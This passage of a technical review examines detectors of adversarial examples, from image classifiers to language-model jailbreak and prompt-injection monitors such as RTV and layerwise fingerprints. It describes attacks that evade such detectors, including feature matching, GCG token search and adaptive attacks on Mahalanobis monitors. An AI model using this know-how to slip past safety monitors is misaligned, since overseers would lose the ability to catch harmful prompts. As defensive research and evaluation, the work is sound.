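| | informed | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

An attacker can easily disguise the spread, but disguising the response to noise is harder, and disguising both at once is harder still. Larger batches also help the detector, because a difference too small to detect in one image can become clear across 50.

Zhou and colleagues didn't describe a feature-matching attack, which might do better. If the attacker matched each query to a different clean image, the spread of the penultimate activations would look normal. The response to noise might still reveal the attack unless the attacker averaged over the noise, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

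Attackers can also hide adversarial queries among ordinary traffic. When 80% of the queries in each batch of 50 were clean, USAD detected 35.0% of the batches, even though the attacker didn't know about the detector. An alarm also doesn't identify which images in the batch are adversarial. Batch tests seem better suited to detecting a sustained attack, such as a decision-based one that makes thousands of queries, than to stopping a single adversarial image.

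### Adversarial training

Adversarial training generates attacks while the classifier trains and teaches it to label them correctly. Small pixel changes then can't move the late activations as far, which should make it harder to turn a bird's activations into an airplane's. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Engstrom and colleagues that matching the logits of an image from another class is hard on networks trained this way. They think their logit-matching attack would probably fail if odds-testing used such a network, but they leave open how secure the combination would be.

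Borji evaded a Mahalanobis detector on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, again without weakening the attack. But those images keep their own class and their perturbations have no size limit, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could match another class with a small perturbation.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. One defence, which kept only the largest activations in each layer, had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack when combined with adversarial training, but a stronger attack reduced this to 0.16%. An adversarially trained network with a detector should therefore have to outperform the same network without the detector.

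Vashagh and Razavi-Far apply adversarial training to the detector instead. They train a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, to recover the true label from images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier to classify. The original classifier doesn't change. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label.

Informed PGD attacks with ε = 8/255 bypassed the detector 57.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, 56.9% on SVHN and 51.3% on STL-10. These rates are far lower than the Mahalanobis detector's 97% to 100%. In one test on CIFAR-10, removing the adversarial training raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%.

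The verifier's success is weak evidence for modelling activations, because the verifier has no density model and uses activations only in training, where the attacks' activations must also resemble those of the target class. Removing that requirement improved detection. On CIFAR-10 the bypass rate fell to 51.1%, though the verifier became less accurate on clean images. Without the requirement, the verifier is essentially a second, more robust classifier, which is consistent with a theorem linking detection to robust classification.

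The verifier did much worse on C&W attacks with an L2 budget of 3.0. The bypass rate was 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 2.7% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate, although its AUROC was 64.5%.

Image size may explain part of the difference. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 in every value has an L2 length of 1.74. The L2 budget of 3.0 therefore allows much larger changes than the verifier was trained on. Full-size STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, so the same change has an L2 length of 5.2, and the L2 budget is tighter than the 8/255 limit.

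## Is detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them correctly?

Detection looks like the easier task. To classify an altered photograph of a bird correctly, a network has to identify it as a bird, while a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) add in *When Not to Classify* that a correct label is sometimes useless. If attackers alter their own pictures and nobody else sees the output, the defender gains nothing from labeling them correctly, but could block the sender after detecting the attack.

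*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that any detector that withstands every attack within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2, although the classifier may be too slow to run in practice.

### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem treats an image classifier and its detector as one system, which outputs either a class or a rejection. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. Requiring the correct label on x rules out a system that rejects everything. The system's robust accuracy is the share of clean images on which it is robust. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so it is robust on x only if it labels every image within ε of x correctly.

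Tramèr builds a new classifier from the system. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess a class at random.

The new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's robust accuracy at ε. To see why, suppose the system is robust at ε on a clean image x, and the attacker can move x to any x̂ within ε/2. There are three cases.

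- The system accepts x̂. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the label is correct.
- The system rejects x̂ but accepts some x′ within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the label of x′ is correct.
- The system rejects every image within ε/2 of x̂. This can't happen, because x is one of those images and the system accepts it.

The new classifier is also at least as accurate as the system on clean images, because it copies the system's label whenever there is one.

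For example, suppose images are points on a line, ε is 8, and a clean picture of a bird sits at 0. The system labels points from −2 to 2 "bird", rejects other points within 8 of 0, and labels points beyond that "airplane". If the attacker moves the picture to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where the only accepted points are birds, and returns "bird". If the attacker could move the picture to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and might return "airplane".

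Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. One or two flipped bits always produce an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver corrects errors by choosing the nearest valid message. This works for only one error, because two errors turn 000 into something closer to 111. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and the size of the perturbation corresponds to the number of errors.

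### From a classifier to a detector

The theorem has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject x̂ whenever the classifier gives some image within ε/2 of x̂ a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε, and the detector accepts the result x̂ with the wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of x̂ has that wrong label, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof needs a halfway point, which exists under the L2 and max norms but not under some other measures.

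This construction reduces clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean image with the correct label only if the classifier is robust on that image, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. If a classifier has 94% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, the resulting detector would cover attacks up to 16/255 but would reject or mislabel 26% of clean images.

Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from running time and a factor of two in the distance. That factor can still be valuable. Tramèr measured 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a CIFAR-10 classifier from 2021, while similar models from the same work score about 64% at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. If running time didn't matter, the option to reject inputs could raise robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 15 points.

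Some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. On certain tasks, for instance, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. The theorem extends this trade-off to detectors at 2ε, although Tramèr's text gives the distance as ε/2. Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to compute don't apply to detectors, because the theorem guarantees only a slow classifier.

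### Why a classifier too slow to run still matters

The slow step is the search for an accepted image. At ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4/255, so each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, giving up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. Gradient descent can search much faster, but it may miss an accepted image.

Tramèr still uses the theorem to judge whether a detector's reported results are plausible, because the new classifier needs no extra training data. It uses the existing system unchanged and does all its extra computation when it receives an image. Some evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task with Gaussian data, greater robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy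 on the training images, so the remaining failures occur on new images. If data is the main limit, a slow classifier that far outperforms the best fast ones on the same data would be a breakthrough, and so would any detector that implies one. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has shown that extra computation can't help.

Later work weakens this argument somewhat. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. RobustBench, which doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, lists the classifier's robust accuracy as 73.71% at 8/255, about eight points above the best comparable model from 2021. So computing power can partly make up for a lack of real images.

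But the gains are slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, they estimated that people also score about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer show their original class.

### What detection results imply

To apply the check, Tramèr has to convert a paper's error rates into robust accuracy. A system can fail because the classifier mislabels the clean image, the detector rejects the clean image, or the detector misses the attack. If these failures never overlap, they add up, so

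robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (clean error + false positive rate + false negative rate).

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. Tramèr calculates that the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues has a robust accuracy of at least 81% at a distance of 20/255 on CIFAR-10. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, but the best classifier available to Tramèr scored 59%.

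The check also covers two detectors that model activations at several layers and compare the predicted class with the alternatives. Miller and colleagues fit a density to each class's activations, using models suited to units that never output negative values. They expect an altered bird that the network calls an airplane to look unusual for an airplane and too typical of a bird. The detector therefore finds the most likely class other than the predicted one, then calculates the relative probabilities of these two classes in two ways, as P from the densities and as Q from the network's output. Its score is the KL divergence,

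P₁ log(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ log(P₂/Q₂).

If the network gives airplane 99% and bird 1%, the score is zero when the densities give the same probabilities and 3.2 when they give airplane 20% and bird 80%.

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, model the classes of an activation's neighbours instead of the activation itself. At each layer, the detector finds the k nearest activations from clean images and counts how many belong to each class. If kᵢ neighbours belong to class i, and the usual share for the predicted class is πᵢ, the score is

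T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k·πᵢ)).

Suppose images classified as airplanes usually have 90% airplanes and 10% birds among their neighbours. With ten neighbours, nine airplanes and one bird give T = 0, while three airplanes and seven birds give T = 10.3. The detector needs no examples of attacks. It converts each layer's T to a p-value, the share of clean images with a T at least as high, and combines the p-values across layers. It repeats this for every possible true class and flags the image if another class fits much better than the predicted one.

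Raghuram and colleagues also designed an attack on their detector. The attacker knows the classifier in full but may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses. The attack moves the activations away from clean images of the true class and towards those of the target class, at all layers together. On CIFAR-10, with L2 changes of up to 4.0, the detector missed at most 19% of these attacks at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The classifier's clean error was 5%, so the robust accuracy is at least

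1 − (0.05 + 0.19 + 0.20) = 56%.

This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.0, where the best one known to Tramèr managed 10%.

The MNIST result is even less plausible. The detector missed at most 5% of attacks with L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often submit a clean image of another digit, which no detector could recognise as an attack. The test must therefore have used an attack far weaker than the strongest possible one.

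The table shows Tramèr's CIFAR-10 results for these detectors and others that use a network's activations or logits. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Detector | Norm | Detection distance | Classification distance | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | L2 | 2.7 | 1.35 | at least 43 | 36 |
| Miller and colleagues | L2 | 2.9 | 1.45 | at least 75 | 30 |
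| Raghuram and colleagues | L2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | at least 56 | 10 |
| Odds-testing | max | 8/255 | 4/255 | at least 66 | 79 |
| Lee and colleagues | max | 20/255 | 10/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | max | 26/255 | 13/255 | at least 80 | 44 |

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors across three datasets. The results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The attacks used to test these detectors were probably too weak, and attackers have since defeated several of them. For example, the generative classifier of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma failed completely against feature matching at 8/255, less than a third of the distance in the table.

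Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Odds-testing passed because it implied nothing implausible, but an adaptive attack at 8/255 evaded it on every image.

### Does the conclusion hold for newer classifiers?

Robust classifiers have improved since 2021, so the implied accuracies are less surprising than they were. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its vision transformer, trained mostly on synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 74.97% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on the same test, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%, according to RobustBench.

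These classifiers can't do better at 10/255 than at 8/255, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. They score at most about 75% at 10/255, at least six points below the 81% implied by Lee and colleagues' results. The true gap is probably larger. In tests of a weaker defended classifier reported in *SDM* (2026), the success rate of one common attack rose from 57% at 8/255 to 80% at 12/255. The 75% limit also applies at 13/255, where it is below the 80% implied for Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's classifier.

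The L2 comparisons are harder to update because current benchmarks mostly use a distance of 0.5. Wu and colleagues reach 86.06% at that distance, which doesn't rule out the accuracies implied at 1.35 to 2.0. We can get a tighter limit for the comparison with Raghuram and colleagues' detector. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so a classifier that withstands every change within an L2 distance of 2.0 also withstands every change of up to 8/255 per value. The best current classifiers therefore score at most about 75% at an L2 distance of 2.0, which doesn't rule out the implied 56%.

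*SDM* reports that the same attack succeeded 98.9% of the time at an L2 distance of 2.0. The best classifiers would do better than the one tested there, but reaching 56% accuracy would be a very large improvement. Tramèr's conclusion probably still holds for Raghuram and colleagues, but confirming it would require testing a current classifier directly. For Feinman and colleagues, the implied accuracy was only seven points above that of the best classifier of 2021, and newer ones may have closed that gap.

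Robust classifiers also make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary classifiers do, which is one reason to prefer a detector. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with the best ordinary one, which has an accuracy of 99.5%. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was 12 points lower on average, and MeanSparse's was 5.9 points lower. But a detector can also wrongly reject clean images. At a false positive rate of 20%, it rejects far more of them than MeanSparse misclassifies.

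### Limits of the check

The check needs a false positive rate and a false negative rate at the same threshold, but many papers report only AUROC. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 80%, yet at a 5% false positive rate one might catch 80% of attacks and the other only 32%, depending on how their scores are distributed. AUROC alone therefore can't be converted into robust accuracy, and Tramèr leaves out papers that report only AUROC.

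Tramèr also treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. Lee and colleagues measured their 81% against attackers who didn't know about the detector. The conflict with the theorem suggests that this figure doesn't hold for every possible attack, but the detector may still catch FGSM as often as they reported. Checking against the theorem is most useful when a paper presents results on fixed attacks as evidence of general robustness.

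The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and some measures of an attack's size don't. For example, an attacker might cover part of an image with a small patch. Adding one patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right takes two small steps, but no single small patch could produce the same result. The theorem also covers only systems that evaluate one image at a time, so it doesn't apply to batch tests such as USAD.

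### Certified detectors and classifiers

Some defences are evaluated with a verifier instead of attacks. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within ε can make the defence fail on a given image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which the proof succeeds. No attack within ε can push accuracy below this figure, so testing with weak attacks can't inflate it.

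The certified results that Tramèr compares closely match the theorem's factor of two. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues has a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. An efficient detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reaches 37% at 8/255. At twice these distances, the classifier has 33% (at 8/255) and the detector has 32% (at 16/255).

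Two pairs of results are limited evidence. Tramèr also considers the theorem less informative for certified defences. Unlimited computing power could plausibly improve such defences, since a verifier could check every image within ε. Certified defences have also been much less accurate than those tested only against attacks. RobustBench lists one classifier from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, but it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.68% for Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier.

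## Does the method carry over to language models?

Density models can be fitted to language-model activations, and Gaussian ones have caught most prompts from several known attacks. They also flag a lot of harmless text that differs from the text they were fitted to. The few tests with attackers who know about the detector have produced conflicting results.

### What changes with text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, and every layer adds another vector to it, computed partly from earlier tokens. The running total is called the residual stream, and most detectors use its value after a chosen layer as the activation.

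A language model produces one activation per layer for every token, whereas an image classifier produces only one per layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Scoring every token would produce more false alarms, as combining layers does. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of clean 100-token prompts would trigger at least one. Many detectors therefore use only the last token or the last few, whose activations can draw on the whole prompt.

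Language models usually have no classes to condition on, so a detector can't check a prompt against its predicted class as I-defender does with images. A detector for text typically fits one density to all clean prompts, or one to harmless requests and another to harmful ones.

The attacker's aim is different too. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in a document or email that the model is processing for someone else.

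Tokens can't change by a small amount, so the attacker can't just follow the gradient as with pixels. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes the standard alternative, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG uses the gradient to choose candidate replacements for tokens in the string. Because the gradient is only a rough guide, GCG tests a batch of candidates, keeps the best one and repeats.

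### What becomes of the perturbation budget

For images, the budget ε keeps the altered picture looking like the original. Text has no good equivalent, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. A jailbreak also only has to preserve the harmful request. It can be conspicuous, since the attacker is often the user.

A defender could count the tokens that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces, much as the L0 norm counts changed pixels. This suits GCG, although even short strings leave a huge search space, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. The count doesn't suit attacks that rewrite the whole prompt, translate it into Zulu or encode it in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

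Tramèr's theorem could apply to text if changes are measured by edit distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. However, the theorem assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label, and adding a single "not" can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

Robust accuracy has no fixed meaning without an agreed budget. Papers instead report the success rate of particular attacks, often with a limit on the number of search steps, so these figures don't cover the worst case.

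### A diffusion model of single-token activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on the activations of two Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They ran a billion tokens of web text through each Llama model and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer. The diffusion models treat each token's activation as a separate data point and receive no information about the surrounding tokens.

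Training mixes an activation z with Gaussian noise n,

z_t = (1 − t)·z + t·n,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. A network u then learns to predict n − z from the mixture, with the loss

‖u(z_t, t) − (n − z)‖².

Even a perfect network has some loss, because different pairs of z and n can produce the same mixture.

For the smaller Llama, Luo and colleagues trained networks with 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest is bigger than the language model itself. The loss fell smoothly with the number of arithmetic operations C used in training:

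L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169).

The estimated floor of the loss is 0.52, and each 60-fold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and this floor. The largest network used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76. Halving the gap again, to reach 0.64, would take about 10²¹ operations.

Larger networks also generated more realistic activations. The Fréchet distance between generated and real activations fell from 0.68 for the smallest network to 0.53 for the largest, while two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart. But this distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian fitted to the same data should also score well.

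Better evidence comes from adding noise to real activations, removing it with the diffusion model and putting the results back into the larger Llama. This raised Llama's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when a sparse autoencoder rebuilt each activation from a small number of active features.

Luo and colleagues suggest that high diffusion loss "might similarly flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations", but they left testing this to future work. Such a detector would have to average the loss over several draws of noise, because a single draw gives an erratic score. It could also miss a prompt whose activations are each ordinary but form an unusual sequence.

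In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) later used the loss to measure how typical activations are. Their models process proteins, with amino acids in place of words. When they pushed activations in a chosen direction to change a property of the protein, the loss rose with the strength of the push. Removing noise with the diffusion model lowered it again.

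The loss therefore responds to direct edits to activations. An adversarial prompt can change activations only through the input, so its effect may be much harder to detect. Hinjos and Urcelay didn't test any attacks.

Other papers use similar models for different purposes. *MANATEE* proposes a defence against jailbreaks. The defence learns the distribution of harmless activations and moves anomalous ones towards it, much as PixelDefend does with images. *RLFR* (2025) uses a flow-based model of hidden states to provide a reward for training a language model.

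### A Mahalanobis detector for adversarial prompts

Derya and Sunar's detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), reduces each prompt to 15 numbers. It builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. RTV estimates this direction rₖ at layer k from the difference between the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts. For each token position p, it then computes

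F(k, p) = cos(rₖ, zₖ,ₚ),

the cosine of the angle between the direction and the activation. It does this at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B for the last five tokens.

RTV fits one Gaussian to 100 harmless prompts and another to 100 harmful ones. Each covariance matrix has 120 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 100 prompts. Derya and Sunar therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the sample covariance S with a round Gaussian's:

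Σ = (1 − s)·S + s·m·I.

Here m is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and a formula chooses the weight s from the data.

The suspicion score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two groups. RTV flags a prompt only if it resembles neither group, so a plainly harmful request counts as normal, and RTV leaves the language model to refuse it. The method therefore detects signs of an attack rather than harmful topics. Fitting it requires no examples of jailbreaks.

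The main test used 164 prompts from an attack that Derya and Sunar had designed to evade JBShield, an earlier detector. RTV had an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught all 164 prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 81.1% of them at 1%. The clean test set had only 200 prompts, so the 1% threshold depends on two false alarms. Derya and Sunar had studied this attack's activations before designing RTV, which gives RTV an advantage on this test.

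They then tested nine other attacks, with 50 prompts each. The table gives the detection rates in per cent, with RTV's threshold set for 5% false alarms. JBShield had examples of each attack to learn from.

| Attack | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| SAA | 100 | 100 |
| DrAttack | 100 | 97 |
| Puzzler | 100 | 99 |
| Zulu | 100 | 99 |
| Base64 | 100 | 97 |
| IJP | 96 | 91 |
| GCG | 88 | 98 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 97 |
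| PAIR | 58 | 77 |

RTV does worst on PAIR, which uses a language model to write fluent prompts whose activations are close to those of harmless ones. The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 are hard to interpret because the clean prompts were in English. RTV might also flag a harmless question in Zulu, which the test didn't check.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew RTV in full. Two versions of the attack succeeded on 4% and 7% of prompts, and both needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the formula printed for the attack seems to have the wrong sign. The term meant to make prompts look harmless gets smaller as they move away from the harmless group, so minimising the formula would favour more unusual prompts.

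Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. They argue that suppressing refusal moves the cosines away from harmless values, while evading RTV requires matching those values. But at layer 18, the cosines are positive for harmless prompts, negative for harmful ones, and near zero for the prompts that evaded JBShield. The attack therefore seems to have moved harmful requests towards the harmless group, so the conflict may be weaker than they suggest.

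Derya and Sunar also cite Bailey and colleagues, who evaded Mahalanobis detectors on raw activations by searching for inputs that produced both harmful output and ordinary-looking activations, an approach close to feature matching. They say this attack needs direct access to the continuous vectors that represent the tokens. Someone running an open model has that access, unlike someone who can only type text. Derya and Sunar didn't test RTV against an attacker with this access.

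### Are the detectors responding to the attack?

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, model how the last token's activation changes from one layer to the next. With δₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ, each layer's score is

sₖ = ‖(δₖ − μₖ) / σₖ‖,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry on 200 clean prompts. A second Mahalanobis distance, with a Ledoit–Wolf covariance matrix, combines the layers' scores. Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10%. The table gives the range over four language models.

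| Input | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak with a role-play template (DAN) | 92–100 |
| Jailbreak with softer role-play | 62–100 |
| Jailbreak with GCG | 65.5–99 |
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 27–92 |
| Clean prompt | 13–22 |

The detector often flags harmful requests even when nobody has disguised them, so part of its success on jailbreaks may come from reacting to the harmful topic. On one model, it flagged 92% of plain harmful requests and 99% of GCG attacks, so the GCG result is weak evidence that it can recognise an attack.

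The method's results on prompt injections are better evidence, because each altered email or coding question had a clean counterpart. It caught every injection that contained ordinary text, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%. When the injection was computer code hidden in a coding question, it caught between 43% and 100%, depending on the model. For these tests, the method had to be calibrated on clean examples from the same task, because calibration on general instructions didn't carry over to emails or coding questions.

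The best layer again depended on the attack. Jailbreaks were easiest to detect in the first few layers and prompt injections in the middle ones. Min and colleagues tested informed attackers only in a different setting, where the attacker also trains the language model, so it is unclear how well the detector would catch a jailbreak designed to evade it.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on six language models. They fitted each detector to about 206,000 safe examples, using the activation at the last token of the model's own response. The table gives results for the five larger models, in per cent. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples.

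| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 84.3–91.4 | 41–64 |
| Gaussian mixture | 86.1–94.2 | 38–73 |
| Linear probe | 97.2–99.3 | 90–96 |

Each figure is an average over harmful requests, toxic text and a pool of eight jailbreak methods, so it doesn't show how well the detectors catch attacks in particular.

### Unfamiliar text

Some density models have been tested only on unusual inputs or behaviour other than adversarial examples. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to the angles between normal prompts' activations and a reference direction, then uses it to flag harmful prompts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies Mahalanobis distances and a normalizing flow to activations to detect unusual behaviour by the model.

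Unfamiliar inputs don't always produce unfamiliar activations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) adds a Mahalanobis detector to a guard model, a language model that checks for unsafe text. The detector helped most on datasets whose activations were clearly separate from those of the training data. Many of the other datasets produced activations similar to those of the training data, possibly because the network had discarded distinctions that weren't useful in training.

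The opposite mistake, flagging harmless text because it is unfamiliar, can be very common. Chen and colleagues' own detector converts activations to sparse autoencoder features, groups the safe examples into clusters, and measures how far each input is from the nearest cluster's centre. They set its threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe text, then tested it on two unfamiliar collections of harmless text. It flagged between 12% and 92% of this text, depending on the language model.

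Adjusting the scores separately for each cluster reduced these false alarms to at most 4.1%. The adjustment used labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The unsafe examples included jailbreaks, so the adjusted detector no longer relies only on clean data.
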